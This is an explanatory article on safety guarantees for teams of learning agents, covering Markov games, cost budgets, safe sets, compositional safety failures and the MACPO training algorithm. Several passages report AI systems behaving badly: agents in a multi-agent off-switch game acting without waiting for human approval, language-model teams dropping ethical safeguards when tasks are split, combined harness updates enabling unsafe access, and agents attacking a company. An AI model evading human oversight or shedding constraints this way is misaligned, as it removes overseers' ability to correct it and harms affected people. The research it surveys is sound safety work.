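# Safety guarantees for teams of learning agents

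## Learning agents, teams and safety requirements

A learning agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by a rule learned from data rather than written by an engineer. Many such agents work in teams. Warehouse robots share a floor, drones search a disaster site together, and cars drive in a platoon, a closely spaced column. The teams can be large. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes robot-coordination models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses. A safety guarantee for a team is a statement that its behaviour will meet a given requirement, together with a proof and its assumptions. To understand a guarantee, a reader needs some knowledge of how researchers model teams and specify requirements.

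### From one agent to a Markov game

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. It may fix one action for each observation or give each action a probability. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. The learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the long run. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the algorithm works from noisy samples, without an accurate description of the environment. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so the rule is encoded in many numerical parameters and nobody can simply read it.

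The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman pointed out that this model cannot represent a second agent that also adapts, because it can only treat the other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He adopted a more general model from game theory, the Markov game, and worked out the case of two opponents. In a team, by contrast, the agents share one reward.

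Two warehouse robots, A and B, will serve as the example. Their aisles cross in a single cell. As a Markov game the crossing has four ingredients:

- **States.** Both robots still have to cross, or only A does, or only B, or neither, or they have collided.
- **Joint actions.** At each time step every robot that still has to cross either goes or waits. The robots choose at the same moment, and the pair of choices is the joint action.
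- **Transitions.** For each state and joint action the model gives the probability of every possible next state. Chance plays no part here. A robot that goes alone gets across, two that go together collide, and two that wait stay where they are.
- **Team reward.** The team loses one point per time step until the episode ends. An episode is one run from start to finish, and it ends when no robot has left to cross or when the two collide.

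The outcome depends on both robots' actions, since "go" is disastrous only if the other robot also chooses it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with the same pattern: two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. The number of joint actions also grows quickly. Two robots with two choices each have four, while twenty robots with five choices each have 5<sup>20</sup>, about 95 trillion. A learner that samples every joint action needs data in proportion to their number, a problem Chen and colleagues call the curse of multi-agency.

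### Joint policies and local observation

A joint policy is the policies of all team members taken together. For each state it gives a probability to every joint action. It is a product policy if each agent draws its action independently of the others' draws, so that the probabilities multiply:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \times \cdots \times \pi_n(a_n \mid s).$$

Suppose both robots have to cross and each goes with probability 1/2. If they draw independently, both go with probability 1/4. Now let them share one coin: on heads A goes and B waits, on tails B goes and A waits. Each robot still goes half the time, yet they never go together, and an inspector who watched one robot alone could not tell the two teams apart. *V-Learning* (2021) defines the difference in just these terms, as one random sample shared by all agents against a separate, independent sample for each.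 In a product policy where A goes with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, the chance of a collision in that step is $pq$. It is zero only if one of the robots never goes while both are waiting to cross. (Usage varies. Adalat and colleagues define every joint policy as a product, whereas Chen and colleagues keep "product policy" for the independent case.)

So far both robots have acted on the full state. On a real floor, shelves block the view, and each robot has only its own local observation. Suppose a robot at the crossing observes whether it still has to cross, but nothing about the other robot. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains that agents in this position usually need a memory, because a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. For example, a robot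 without memory cannot follow the sensible rule "wait one step, then go", because its observation is the same before and after the wait. A traffic light above the cell would help in a different way, by replacing the shared coin with a signal both robots observe. Given the light, their draws can be independent again.

Most current methods train such teams by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the actions and policies of all agents. During execution each agent acts on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls this the dominant coordination model and notes that the central infrastructure it needs in training may not exist in fully distributed or privacy-sensitive settings. Amato says the idea has never been formally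 defined, and counts as centralised any information or coordination that is present in training but missing during execution. For example, a simulator has the positions of both robots as they approach the cell, but on the floor neither robot has this information, so a safety argument that relied on it in training has to be made again without it.

### Three ways to write a safety requirement

The definitions of "safe" collected in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) range from never reaching a state that humans have labelled unsafe to being able to get back from any state to any other, so that every error is reversible. The simplest way to give an algorithm a safety signal it can compute is to subtract a penalty from the team reward for each collision, but this sets no limit on collisions. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and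 colleagues, 2023) reports that early navigation systems using such penalties had perfect records with few agents, but violation rates above 3% in tests with eight agents for one system and twenty for another. Researchers therefore often state the safety requirement separately from the reward.

The crossing needs a few numbers before it can show how the requirements differ. Suppose that both robots have to cross in one episode out of 100, and that the other 99 split evenly between "only A" and "only B". If both robots always go at once, every episode lasts one step and one in 100 ends in a collision. If B always waits one step first, nobody collides, and the average episode lasts about 1.5 steps. The same holds if A is the one to wait. (If both wait one step, they meet in the cell one step later.)

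**A budget on expected cost.** A constrained Markov game adds a cost to the model, which counts harm as the reward counts success, and sets an upper limit $d$ on its expected sum over an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Suppose a collision has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1. The team that always goes at once has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which meets the budget. It is also the fastest team, so an algorithm that maximises reward within the budget ought to select it. On a floor with 10,000 such episodes a day, this team would have 100 collisions a day on average while still satisfying the constraint. If the budget drops to 0.5, the best team has A go at once while B either goes or waits a step with equal probability, which halves the collisions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes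 that optimal policies under constraints of this kind may have to be random.

The budget is popular because the cost sum has the same mathematical form as the reward sum, so constrained training algorithms can handle the two together (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The probability that an episode contains any violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so a budget of 1 with a collision cost of 100 keeps collisions to at most one episode in 100. This guarantee weakens if costs are discounted, as they are in many papers, because a cost at step $t$ then counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as about 37, so the same budget allows it in up to 2.7% of episodes.

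**Staying inside a safe set.** The designer specifies a set of safe states and requires a team that starts in the set to stay in it at every time step. At the crossing, the safe set consists of the four states without a collision. For robots moving in open space, it might contain all arrangements in which every pair is more than a minimum distance apart. The team that always goes at once violates this requirement, and so would a team that collided once in a million episodes, because the requirement applies to every time step rather than to an average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass. The robot may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and handling earlier glasses safely does not make up for breaking one.

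A safety requirement can also be a **temporal-logic formula**, which describes whole sequences of states. "Always X" means that X holds at every step. "X until Y" means that X holds at every step until Y becomes true. "Always no collision" expresses the same requirement as the safe set, but "B waits until A is across" also specifies who goes first. (In an episode where A has nothing to cross, A counts as across from the start.) Adalat and colleagues use a weak "until", which also allows B to wait forever if A never gets across. A strong "until" would require A to get across, so the formula would no longer be a safety property. Garg and colleagues make the usual distinction that safety means something bad never happens, while liveness means something good eventually does. A team that stands still forever stays within its collision budget and safe set and satisfies its weak "until" formulas,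 but it doesn't deliver anything.

Formulas are most useful where the past matters. For example, under the rule "after a brake fault, a robot waits until a technician has cleared it", whether a robot may go now depends on earlier events that cannot be read from its position. The standard remedy, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far a run has got in satisfying or breaking the formula, and to add the automaton's state to the state of the game. The brake rule needs only one extra bit, which records whether a fault is still open. In the enlarged game, the formula can again be expressed as a safe set.

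On the crossing the three forms sort the teams as follows.

| Joint policy | Average episode | Collisions per 100 episodes | Cost budget of 1 | Safe set | "B waits until A is across" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go at once | 1 step | 1 | met | violated | violated |
| A waits one step | about 1.5 steps | 0 | met | met | violated |
| B waits one step | about 1.5 steps | 0 | met | met | met |

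### What a guarantee covers

Guarantees that use the same form of requirement can differ in when they start to apply. Zhao and colleagues separate methods whose final policy satisfies the constraints from methods in which every intermediate policy does so too. The weaker guarantee may be enough for robots that train in a simulator and then stop learning, since simulated crashes hurt nobody, but it is not enough for robots that learn on the warehouse floor. The stronger guarantee requires either a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment or a safe starting policy from which the algorithm cautiously widens its range, and in both cases the agent explores less. Without either, the stronger guarantee is hard to obtain. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states that in deep reinforcement learning it is typically impossible to guarantee that an agent never runs a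 constraint-violating policy during training.

Guarantees also differ in whether they hold in expectation or on every run. This is separate from whether they limit each step or a whole episode. Of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare, one limits the cost at every step, but only in expectation. Another requires the total cost of an episode to stay within its budget with probability 1, which rules out collisions altogether at the crossing. A cap on the probability that an episode contains any violation falls between these two kinds of guarantee. The team that always goes at once would pass a cap of 1% and fail one of 0.5%. A guarantee for every run covers only the runs that are possible in the model. Adalat and colleagues, for example, require their formula to hold on all paths that the policy can produce with positive probability under the model's transitions. If the real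 wheels sometimes slip and the modelled wheels never do, the proof does not cover runs in which they slip.

Guarantees also differ in whom they cover. A per-agent constraint concerns one agent and can be checked on that agent, while a team constraint concerns the joint behaviour. Garg and colleagues sort common robot requirements this way. A speed limit or a distance from a fixed shelf needs the state of one robot, whereas keeping two robots apart needs the state of both. Learning algorithms often mix the two kinds. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own cost limit, although each cost depends on the joint action, and measures the system's safety by the sum of the costs. If a collision at the crossing costs each robot 100, the team that always goes at once leaves both robots exactly on a budget of 1, and the team's cost is 2. A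 thousand robots, each at its limit, may together cost 1,000 per episode. The hard constraints in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical MARL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) must hold for every agent at every time step, but they depend on what that agent observes locally, so they also leave out any danger that no agent's sensors pick up.

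## Why safe agents do not always make a safe team

Engineers would much rather test one agent than a whole team. A single agent has fewer situations to try, and its supplier can test it before anyone knows who its teammates will be. If safety carried over from the members to the team, such tests would be enough. A warning in Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is blunt: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". That is correct, but some teams of safe agents are provably safe, so a designer needs to know where the inference breaks. Written out in full, it has three premises:

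- **Compliance.** Each agent meets its own safety requirement.
- **Entailment.** The agents' requirements together imply the team constraint.
- **Conditions.** The tests or proofs of compliance assumed conditions that still hold once the agents act together.

If all three premises are true, the team is safe. So when a team of supposedly safe agents is unsafe, at least one premise is false. People usually check compliance and assume the other two are true.

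### Small failure rates add up

Compliance is rarely perfect. Suppose each of ten agents breaks its own requirement in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, all ten comply with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, about 0.904, so at least one agent fails in 9.6% of runs. Without independence there is no single answer, but there are limits. If agent $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one agent fails}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i.$$

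If each of ten agents fails in 1% of runs, the share of runs with at least one failure is between 1%, if the agents always fail in the same runs, and 10%, if no two ever do. The upper limit, known as the union bound, holds however the failures are related, so it is the figure to plan with. A designer who wants at most 1% for the team can hold each agent to 0.1%, but this takes ten times as much testing. About 300 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If a thousand agents each failed independently in 1% of runs, only about one run in 23,000 would have no failures.

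Copies of one model probably do not fail independently. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when one copy starts to misbehave in some context, others are likely to follow. The evidence is mainly a single incident, in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. For the ten agents above, failures that coincide lower the chance that at least one agent fails, but they do damage where the design relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes. If an agent and its checker each fail in 1% of runs, both fail in 0.01% of runs when their failures are independent, but in 1% when their failures are perfectly correlated. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* applies the same reasoning to agents that confirm each other's information, and concludes that agreement between near-copies is weaker evidence than it looks.

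The union bound covers only runs in which some agent breaks its own requirement. If a team can come to harm while every agent meets its requirement, the bound does not limit the team's failure rate, and no one could detect these failures from the agents' individual test records.

### One unsafe pair of actions

The two-agent example from Adalat and colleagues is small enough that a reader can check entailment by hand. Only the pair (1,1) is unsafe, and the team gets the highest reward from (1,0), where agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

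| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | safe, best for the team | unsafe |

Replacing the team constraint with a separate requirement for each agent means giving each agent its own list of permitted actions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. Since each agent may pick anything on its list, the team can produce every pair in $R_1 \times R_2$. If both lists contain 1, the team can produce (1,1), which is unsafe. If either list omits 1, the team can no longer produce at least one of the safe pairs (1,0) and (0,1). No two lists permit exactly the safe pairs, because the safe cells of the table form an L and the pairs permitted by two lists always form a rectangle. A designer who wants the separate requirements to entail the team constraint therefore has to give up some safe behaviour, and how much the team loses depends on which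 safe pair is excluded.

### Three meanings of "this agent is safe"

People who call an agent safe may mean at least three different things, and the example separates them.

An agent is **safe alone** if it causes no harm while its teammates are absent or inactive. To test agent 1 for this, an engineer fixes agent 2's choice at 0. An agent 1 that always chooses 1 passes the test, and by symmetry so does an agent 2 that always chooses 1. Together, they produce the harmful outcome (1,1) at every step. Safety in this sense does not compose, meaning that it does not carry over from the individual agents to the team.

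**Safe whatever teammates do** is a much stricter standard. Only 0 meets it, because an agent that chooses 1 is unsafe if its teammate also chooses 1. Agents that each meet this standard do make a safe team, because an agent that is safe against every possible behaviour of its teammates is safe against their actual behaviour. But each agent's list of safe actions shrinks to 0 alone, so the team loses (1,0), its best option. At the warehouse crossing, where 1 means "go" and 0 means "wait", two robots held to this standard would wait for each other forever.

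**Safe if teammates keep a promise** lies between these extremes. A promise is a restriction that the designers build into an agent. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose either action, which allows (1,0) again and still excludes (1,1). The team loses (0,1) but did not need it. Contract shielding, a method covered later, searches for such promises automatically.

| Standard | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Unsafe pair possible? | Best pair possible? |
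|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe alone | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | yes | yes |
| Safe whatever teammates do | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Safe if agent 2 keeps its promise to choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no | yes |

A promise about an agent's behavior is useful only if someone also proves that the agent keeps it. In the example of the two agents that always choose 1, each agent is safe provided the other chooses 0. Neither ever does, so the team is unsafe at every step. A solo test also gives a conditional result, because it assumes that the agent's teammates do nothing, and nobody has promised that they will.

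The same failure can be classed as one of entailment or of conditions, depending on how the requirement is worded. Both agents satisfy "no harm while the teammate chooses 0", but the two statements together do not imply the team constraint. "No harm" does imply it, but the engineer established "no harm" only with an inactive teammate. Either wording works if the designer uses it consistently, but testing the first and then reasoning from the second can make an unsafe team appear safe.

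### Harmless apart, forbidden together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) treats safety in the solo sense as a question about capabilities. It describes each agent by its set of capabilities, such as querying a database or booking a flight. Under the paper's rules, some capabilities together make a further one available. Applying the rules to a set $A$ until they add nothing new gives its closure, $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. The set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

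The proof that safety does not compose needs three capabilities and one rule. As an illustration, let $u_1$ be the ability to read customer records, $u_2$ the ability to send messages outside the company, and $f$ the ability to leak the records, which is forbidden. The rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$.

1. An agent with only $u_1$ cannot apply the rule, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$ and the agent is safe.
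2. An agent with only $u_2$ is safe for the same reason.
3. A team that pools the two can apply the rule, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$ and the team is unsafe.

Safe agents can form an unsafe team only if some rule requires two or more capabilities together. If every rule required only one capability, one could trace any forbidden capability the team reached back, step by step, to a single starting capability, and the agent that held it could have reached the forbidden one alone. Checking the agents one at a time would then be enough.

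For larger teams, Spera proves a coalition criterion. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. A team of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimally unsafe set. Any unsafe pool contains such a set, which can be found by removing capabilities one at a time for as long as the rest stays unsafe. Conversely, any pool that contains such a set is unsafe, because adding capabilities to an unsafe set never makes it safe. An auditor with a complete list of minimally unsafe sets can check each new team against it. The list can be very long, but an auditor without one can compute the closure of the pool in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

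A task has a joint dependency when one step requires two or more conditions at once. Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded or annotated tool-use trajectories, which are sequences of calls to software tools. The share was 47.4% in one public dataset, ToolBench, and 36.5% in the other, TaskBench. An automated rule identified the ToolBench dependencies, and two human annotators checked a tenth of them with substantial agreement. One team processed both datasets, and replication on two more was still pending. The 42.6% measures how common joint dependencies are. It does not measure how many teams of safe agents cause harm, because a joint dependency can be harmless, as in the paper's travel example, where issuing an itinerary requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking.

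Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that rules with joint preconditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how users can combine permissions to gain access they should not have. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. There is also a commercial interest, since Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and, according to a note on the first page, a provisional patent covers the methods.

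Spera overstates the result by writing that an architecture which validates components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety, however careful the component design. The theorem supports this only when validation checks no more than whether each component is safe alone. Components that are safe whatever their teammates do combine safely, and so do components with proven guarantees about their behavior. The model also cannot represent an agent that prevents something, because a new member can only add capabilities. In the model, a supervisor that blocks outgoing messages could not make the leaking team safe, although on a real network it might.

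*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting actual failures, though it studies the parts of a single agent rather than separate agents. A language-model agent has a harness, the software that supplies the model's memory, instructions and tools. Some agents update their own harness as they gain experience. The researchers took pairs of updates to different parts of the harness and ran the agent with neither update, with each alone and with both, which gives the same four cells as the two-action example. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three cells and neither update alone made it less useful.

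Adding both updates produced unsafe behaviour in 22 of 157 pairs on banking tasks from the benchmark AgentDojo, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. No attacker had designed the updates. In the paper's example, one update adds a user called Bob to the group with access to bank accounts, and another stores the details of a new account. Bob can reach the account only after both updates. The rates range from 1.5% to 18%, and the highest is based on only 11 pairs, so they don't support a general estimate. They also may not apply to separate agents, because the parts of a harness all feed the same model.

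Zhang and colleagues found 18 cases in which three updates were safe individually and in pairs but unsafe all together. Testing each update and every pair is therefore not enough. A team of ten agents has 1,013 possible groups of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 triples.

### Conditions that change when the agents meet

An agent can pass an accurate test of the right requirement and still behave differently in a team, because teammates change the value of its actions or which part of the task it sees. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) analyzes a case of this mathematically for corrigibility, which means that an agent lets humans oversee it and switch it off.

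In the single-agent game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or veto its action. Humans veto most harmful actions, but they also make mistakes. An agent that is unsure whether its action is good does best to wait. If it is confident enough, the human's mistakes cost more than the vetoes save, and it does better to decide for itself. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\beta$ measure how error-prone the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

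$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent is called individually corrigible if it is willing to wait while all other agents are off, which is again safety in the solo sense. For example, two agents with $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ each have a threshold of 1, so each waits when alone. But if carrying out both actions brings a known bonus of 2, an agent whose teammate acts will add 2 on average by acting too. This is above the threshold, so it acts without waiting. The same holds for the teammate, so both acting at once is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. The solo test was accurate, but it was carried out with the other agent off, and that condition no longer holds.

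Without the bonus, the problem disappears. If the values of the two actions add up, one agent's action does not change the value of the other's, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents then form a corrigible group. They describe this case as a knife-edge. In the example, each agent is only just willing to wait when $\mu = 1$, so any positive bonus makes it unwilling.

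The experimental evidence comes from language models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents in assigned roles, using the same model for both, on 12 tasks that set a business goal against ethical limits. On the ten consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored about 0.48 lower for ethics than the single agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more tasks outright, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

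The proposed explanation, based on reading transcripts, is that ethical limits get lost when a manager agent splits up the task. One task was to build a news recommender that maximises views. The articles included false stories, which were more popular on average. The single agent combined a language-model predictor with hard-coded safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while the team relied on language-model methods in 37 of 50, almost always without explicit safeguards. A single agent sees the whole problem, but a team member with a narrow subtask may never receive a constraint it would have respected.

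This does not happen with every model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, Shen and colleagues found that the gap shrank to about 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost vanished on a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, only differences in some scenarios. So better training of the individual model can make the conditions premise hold for one task but not another, and we can find out which only by testing the team.

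Testing the team requires access to it, which is harder to get when the agents belong to different companies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that such teams can fail through interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

### Rules that split, and rules an agent can enforce

Safe agents do make a safe team when safety means keeping an expected total under a limit and the agents' individual limits add up to no more than the team's. Suppose ten drones search a burning building and the team may take at most ten points of expected heat damage per mission. If each drone keeps its expected damage to one point, the team stays within its limit. This holds even if the drones tend to suffer damage in the same missions, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected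 values.

A safe team does not guarantee safe agents either. A team of drones can stay within its limit of ten points of harm while the same drone flies through the hottest corridor on every mission and takes all ten. A designer who cares how the harm is distributed has to set individual limits as well. Equal limits of one point would keep one drone from taking all the harm, but they would also forbid sensible uneven splits, such as three points for a well-insulated drone and less for the others. A limit of three points per drone alongside the team limit of ten allows such splits and still protects each drone.

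A rule that every pair of robots must stay more than a distance $r$ apart splits even more cleanly into rules for individual robots. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) defines a team as safe exactly when every robot's neighbourhood, meaning the robots within its communication range, is safe. As long as the range is greater than $r$, this definition catches every violation, because two robots that are too close are always in each other's neighbourhood. A thousand robots form 499,500 pairs, but each robot has to compare its position only with those of the robots in its neighbourhood. The individual rules together are equivalent to the team rule, so splitting it excludes no safe arrangement.

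It works because each robot's rule depends on the positions of the others. In the two-action example, we can likewise give each agent the rule "do not be part of (1,1)". These rules match the team constraint exactly, but they are of little use because an agent that chooses 1 cannot control whether it keeps its rule.

Distance rules have this weakness too. Suppose robots A and B are 2 metres apart, the minimum distance is 1 metre, and B drives towards A at 1 metre per second. A has a shelf behind it and can't retreat. Even if A stops, B's motion alone brings them to the minimum distance after one second. Bousias and colleagues find the same dependence in their equations, where the condition that keeps one robot safe contains its neighbours' control inputs, so guaranteeing it requires their cooperation. A robot with several neighbours can also face conflicting distance rules, a problem that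 also arises with barrier functions.

The problem is more severe in RWARE, a simulated warehouse that Adalat and colleagues use as a benchmark. When a robot carries a requested shelf in the delivery queue, an unloaded robot must not stay in the cell directly ahead of it. The team constraint is that every robot meets this condition, so the individual constraints together entail it by construction. But whether an unloaded robot gets out of the way depends on how its move interacts with the carrier's in the same time step. In some reachable positions, no action by the unloaded robot guarantees that it will meet its condition regardless of what the carrier does.

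A designer who insists on safety whatever teammates do can then leave a robot with no permitted actions. In the two-action example, this standard ruled out the team's best pair of actions. Under the safety rules that Adalat and colleagues chose, three of their six benchmarks had no workable set of separate permissions of this kind. In the warehouse queue, the unloaded robot can meet its safety condition only if the designer also restricts the carrier's actions.

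## Cost budgets in training

Cost budgets are less strict than requiring each agent to be safe whatever its teammates do. The designer sets a limit on average harm, and a training algorithm searches for the most useful team within that limit. The algorithm usually trains all the agents together, so it can account for how one agent's behaviour raises another's costs.

### Putting a price on harm

In a constrained Markov game with budget $d$, let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected sum of rewards that a joint policy $\pi$ earns over an episode and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected sum of costs, both usually discounted. The task is

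$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A joint policy that keeps to the budget is feasible. A game may also have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

Most algorithms remove the constraint by charging for excess cost. The charge appears in the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the price that makes $L$ as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise the price without limit and push $L$ towards minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than a price of zero, which leaves $J_R$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

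Training alternates between two updates. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\eta_\theta$, $\eta_\lambda$ for the step sizes, they are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta J_R - \lambda \nabla_\theta J_C), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (J_C - d)\big).$$

The policy moves up the gradient of $L$. The price rises while the cost is above the budget and falls while it is below.

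The warehouse crossing, with its collision cost of 100, shows how this plays out. Let A always go at once and let B wait one step with probability $w$. Then $J_C = 1 - w$ and $J_R = -1 - 0.505w$, so raising $w$ changes $L$ at the rate $\lambda - 0.505$. Below a price of 0.505, B should never wait. Above it, B should always wait. (At the critical price a collision counts as much as 50.5 time steps.)

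Now suppose the budget is 0.5, the price starts at zero, and the algorithm finds the best policy for each price before changing the price by 0.2 times the excess cost. At first B never waits, the cost is 1, and the price rises by 0.1 per round until it reaches 0.6. B then always waits, the cost drops to 0, and the price falls back to 0.5. After that, the algorithm alternates between a team that is over budget and a team that is slower than it needs to be. If B instead tosses a coin before each episode to choose between never waiting and always waiting, the expected cost is exactly 0.5 and no team within the budget is faster. Only B's rule differs between the rounds, so B can toss the coin alone.

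### MACPO, one agent at a time

Price updates can overshoot, as they do here, and on a real floor each overshoot would cause collisions. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) tried to keep the team within its budgets at every step of training. Their two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, still serve as baselines.

In this version of the constrained Markov game, each agent has its own costs and budgets. An agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, so teammates affect it only through the states they bring about. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the traffic it causes can lead to an accident later.

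One iteration of MACPO goes as follows.

1. The team runs its current joint policy. From the recorded episodes the algorithm estimates advantages, which measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the policy's average in the same state.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The agent whose turn it is looks for the policy change with the largest estimated gain in reward. The change must keep its estimated cost within budget and must stay inside a trust region, where the new policy is close enough to the old one for the recorded data to remain informative. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities move apart.
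4. An exact search is too expensive for a neural network, so the algorithm uses straight-line approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. If $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $H$ is the curvature of the KL divergence and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, the step $x$ solves
$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$
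5. The algorithm tries this step and then shorter ones, until the recorded data indicate a higher reward and a cost within budget.
6. If the approximate solution is infeasible, the agent takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost.
7. The algorithm adjusts the reward estimates for the change the agent has just made, and the next agent takes its turn.

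The sequence prevents a typical failure of simultaneous learning. Suppose that both robots wait at the crossing. If they updated together, each would find that going pays while the other waits, and both would go. In sequence, A learns to go, and B then evaluates its options against the new A. Behind this lies an identity that holds in every game. The advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' individual advantages, provided that each agent's advantage takes the actions of those before it as given:

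$$A(s, a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(s, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}, a_i).$$

### What the theorem promises

Gu and colleagues state a theorem that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, every joint policy in the training sequence satisfies all the budgets and earns at least as much reward as the one before it. This guarantee would cover the whole of training, not only the final policy.

The idealised version needs a safe starting policy and exact advantages for every state and action. It limits the KL divergence in the worst state rather than on average, and it holds back part of each budget as a margin. The margin is the sum of all the agents' KL divergences, multiplied by

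$$\nu = \frac{4\gamma \max |A_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_C$ is the cost advantage and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If an agent's cost is one full unit below its budget, the divergences of the whole team may then add up to at most 1/39,600 in one iteration. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could use up this entire allowance by moving from 50% to about 50.4%.

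MACPO drops the margin, averages the KL divergence over sampled states, approximates the cost linearly and estimates everything from a limited number of episodes. Each of these shortcuts can let through a policy that exceeds the budget, which is why the algorithm needs a recovery step. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) points out that practical updates of neural policies therefore do not guarantee that every run satisfies the constraint. Even the idealised theorem would not guarantee this, because it limits only the expected sum of costs.

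The theorem's proof also contains a mistake, and as printed the theorem can fail when one agent's behaviour raises another's costs. The proof bounds the rise in an agent's cost by the effect of the agent's own policy change plus the margin, and the factor $\nu$ in the margin depends only on how much the agent's own actions affect its cost. Suppose B alone decides whether to block a corridor, and A incurs a cost at every step when it is blocked. A's actions don't affect this cost, so A's cost advantage is zero for every action, and both terms of the bound are zero. The bound then implies that A's expected cost cannot rise, but if B goes from blocking the corridor 10% of the time to 20%, A's cost doubles. The mistake arises because the single-agent inequality behind the proof requires the advantage of the joint action, while Gu and colleagues use the advantage of A's action alone.

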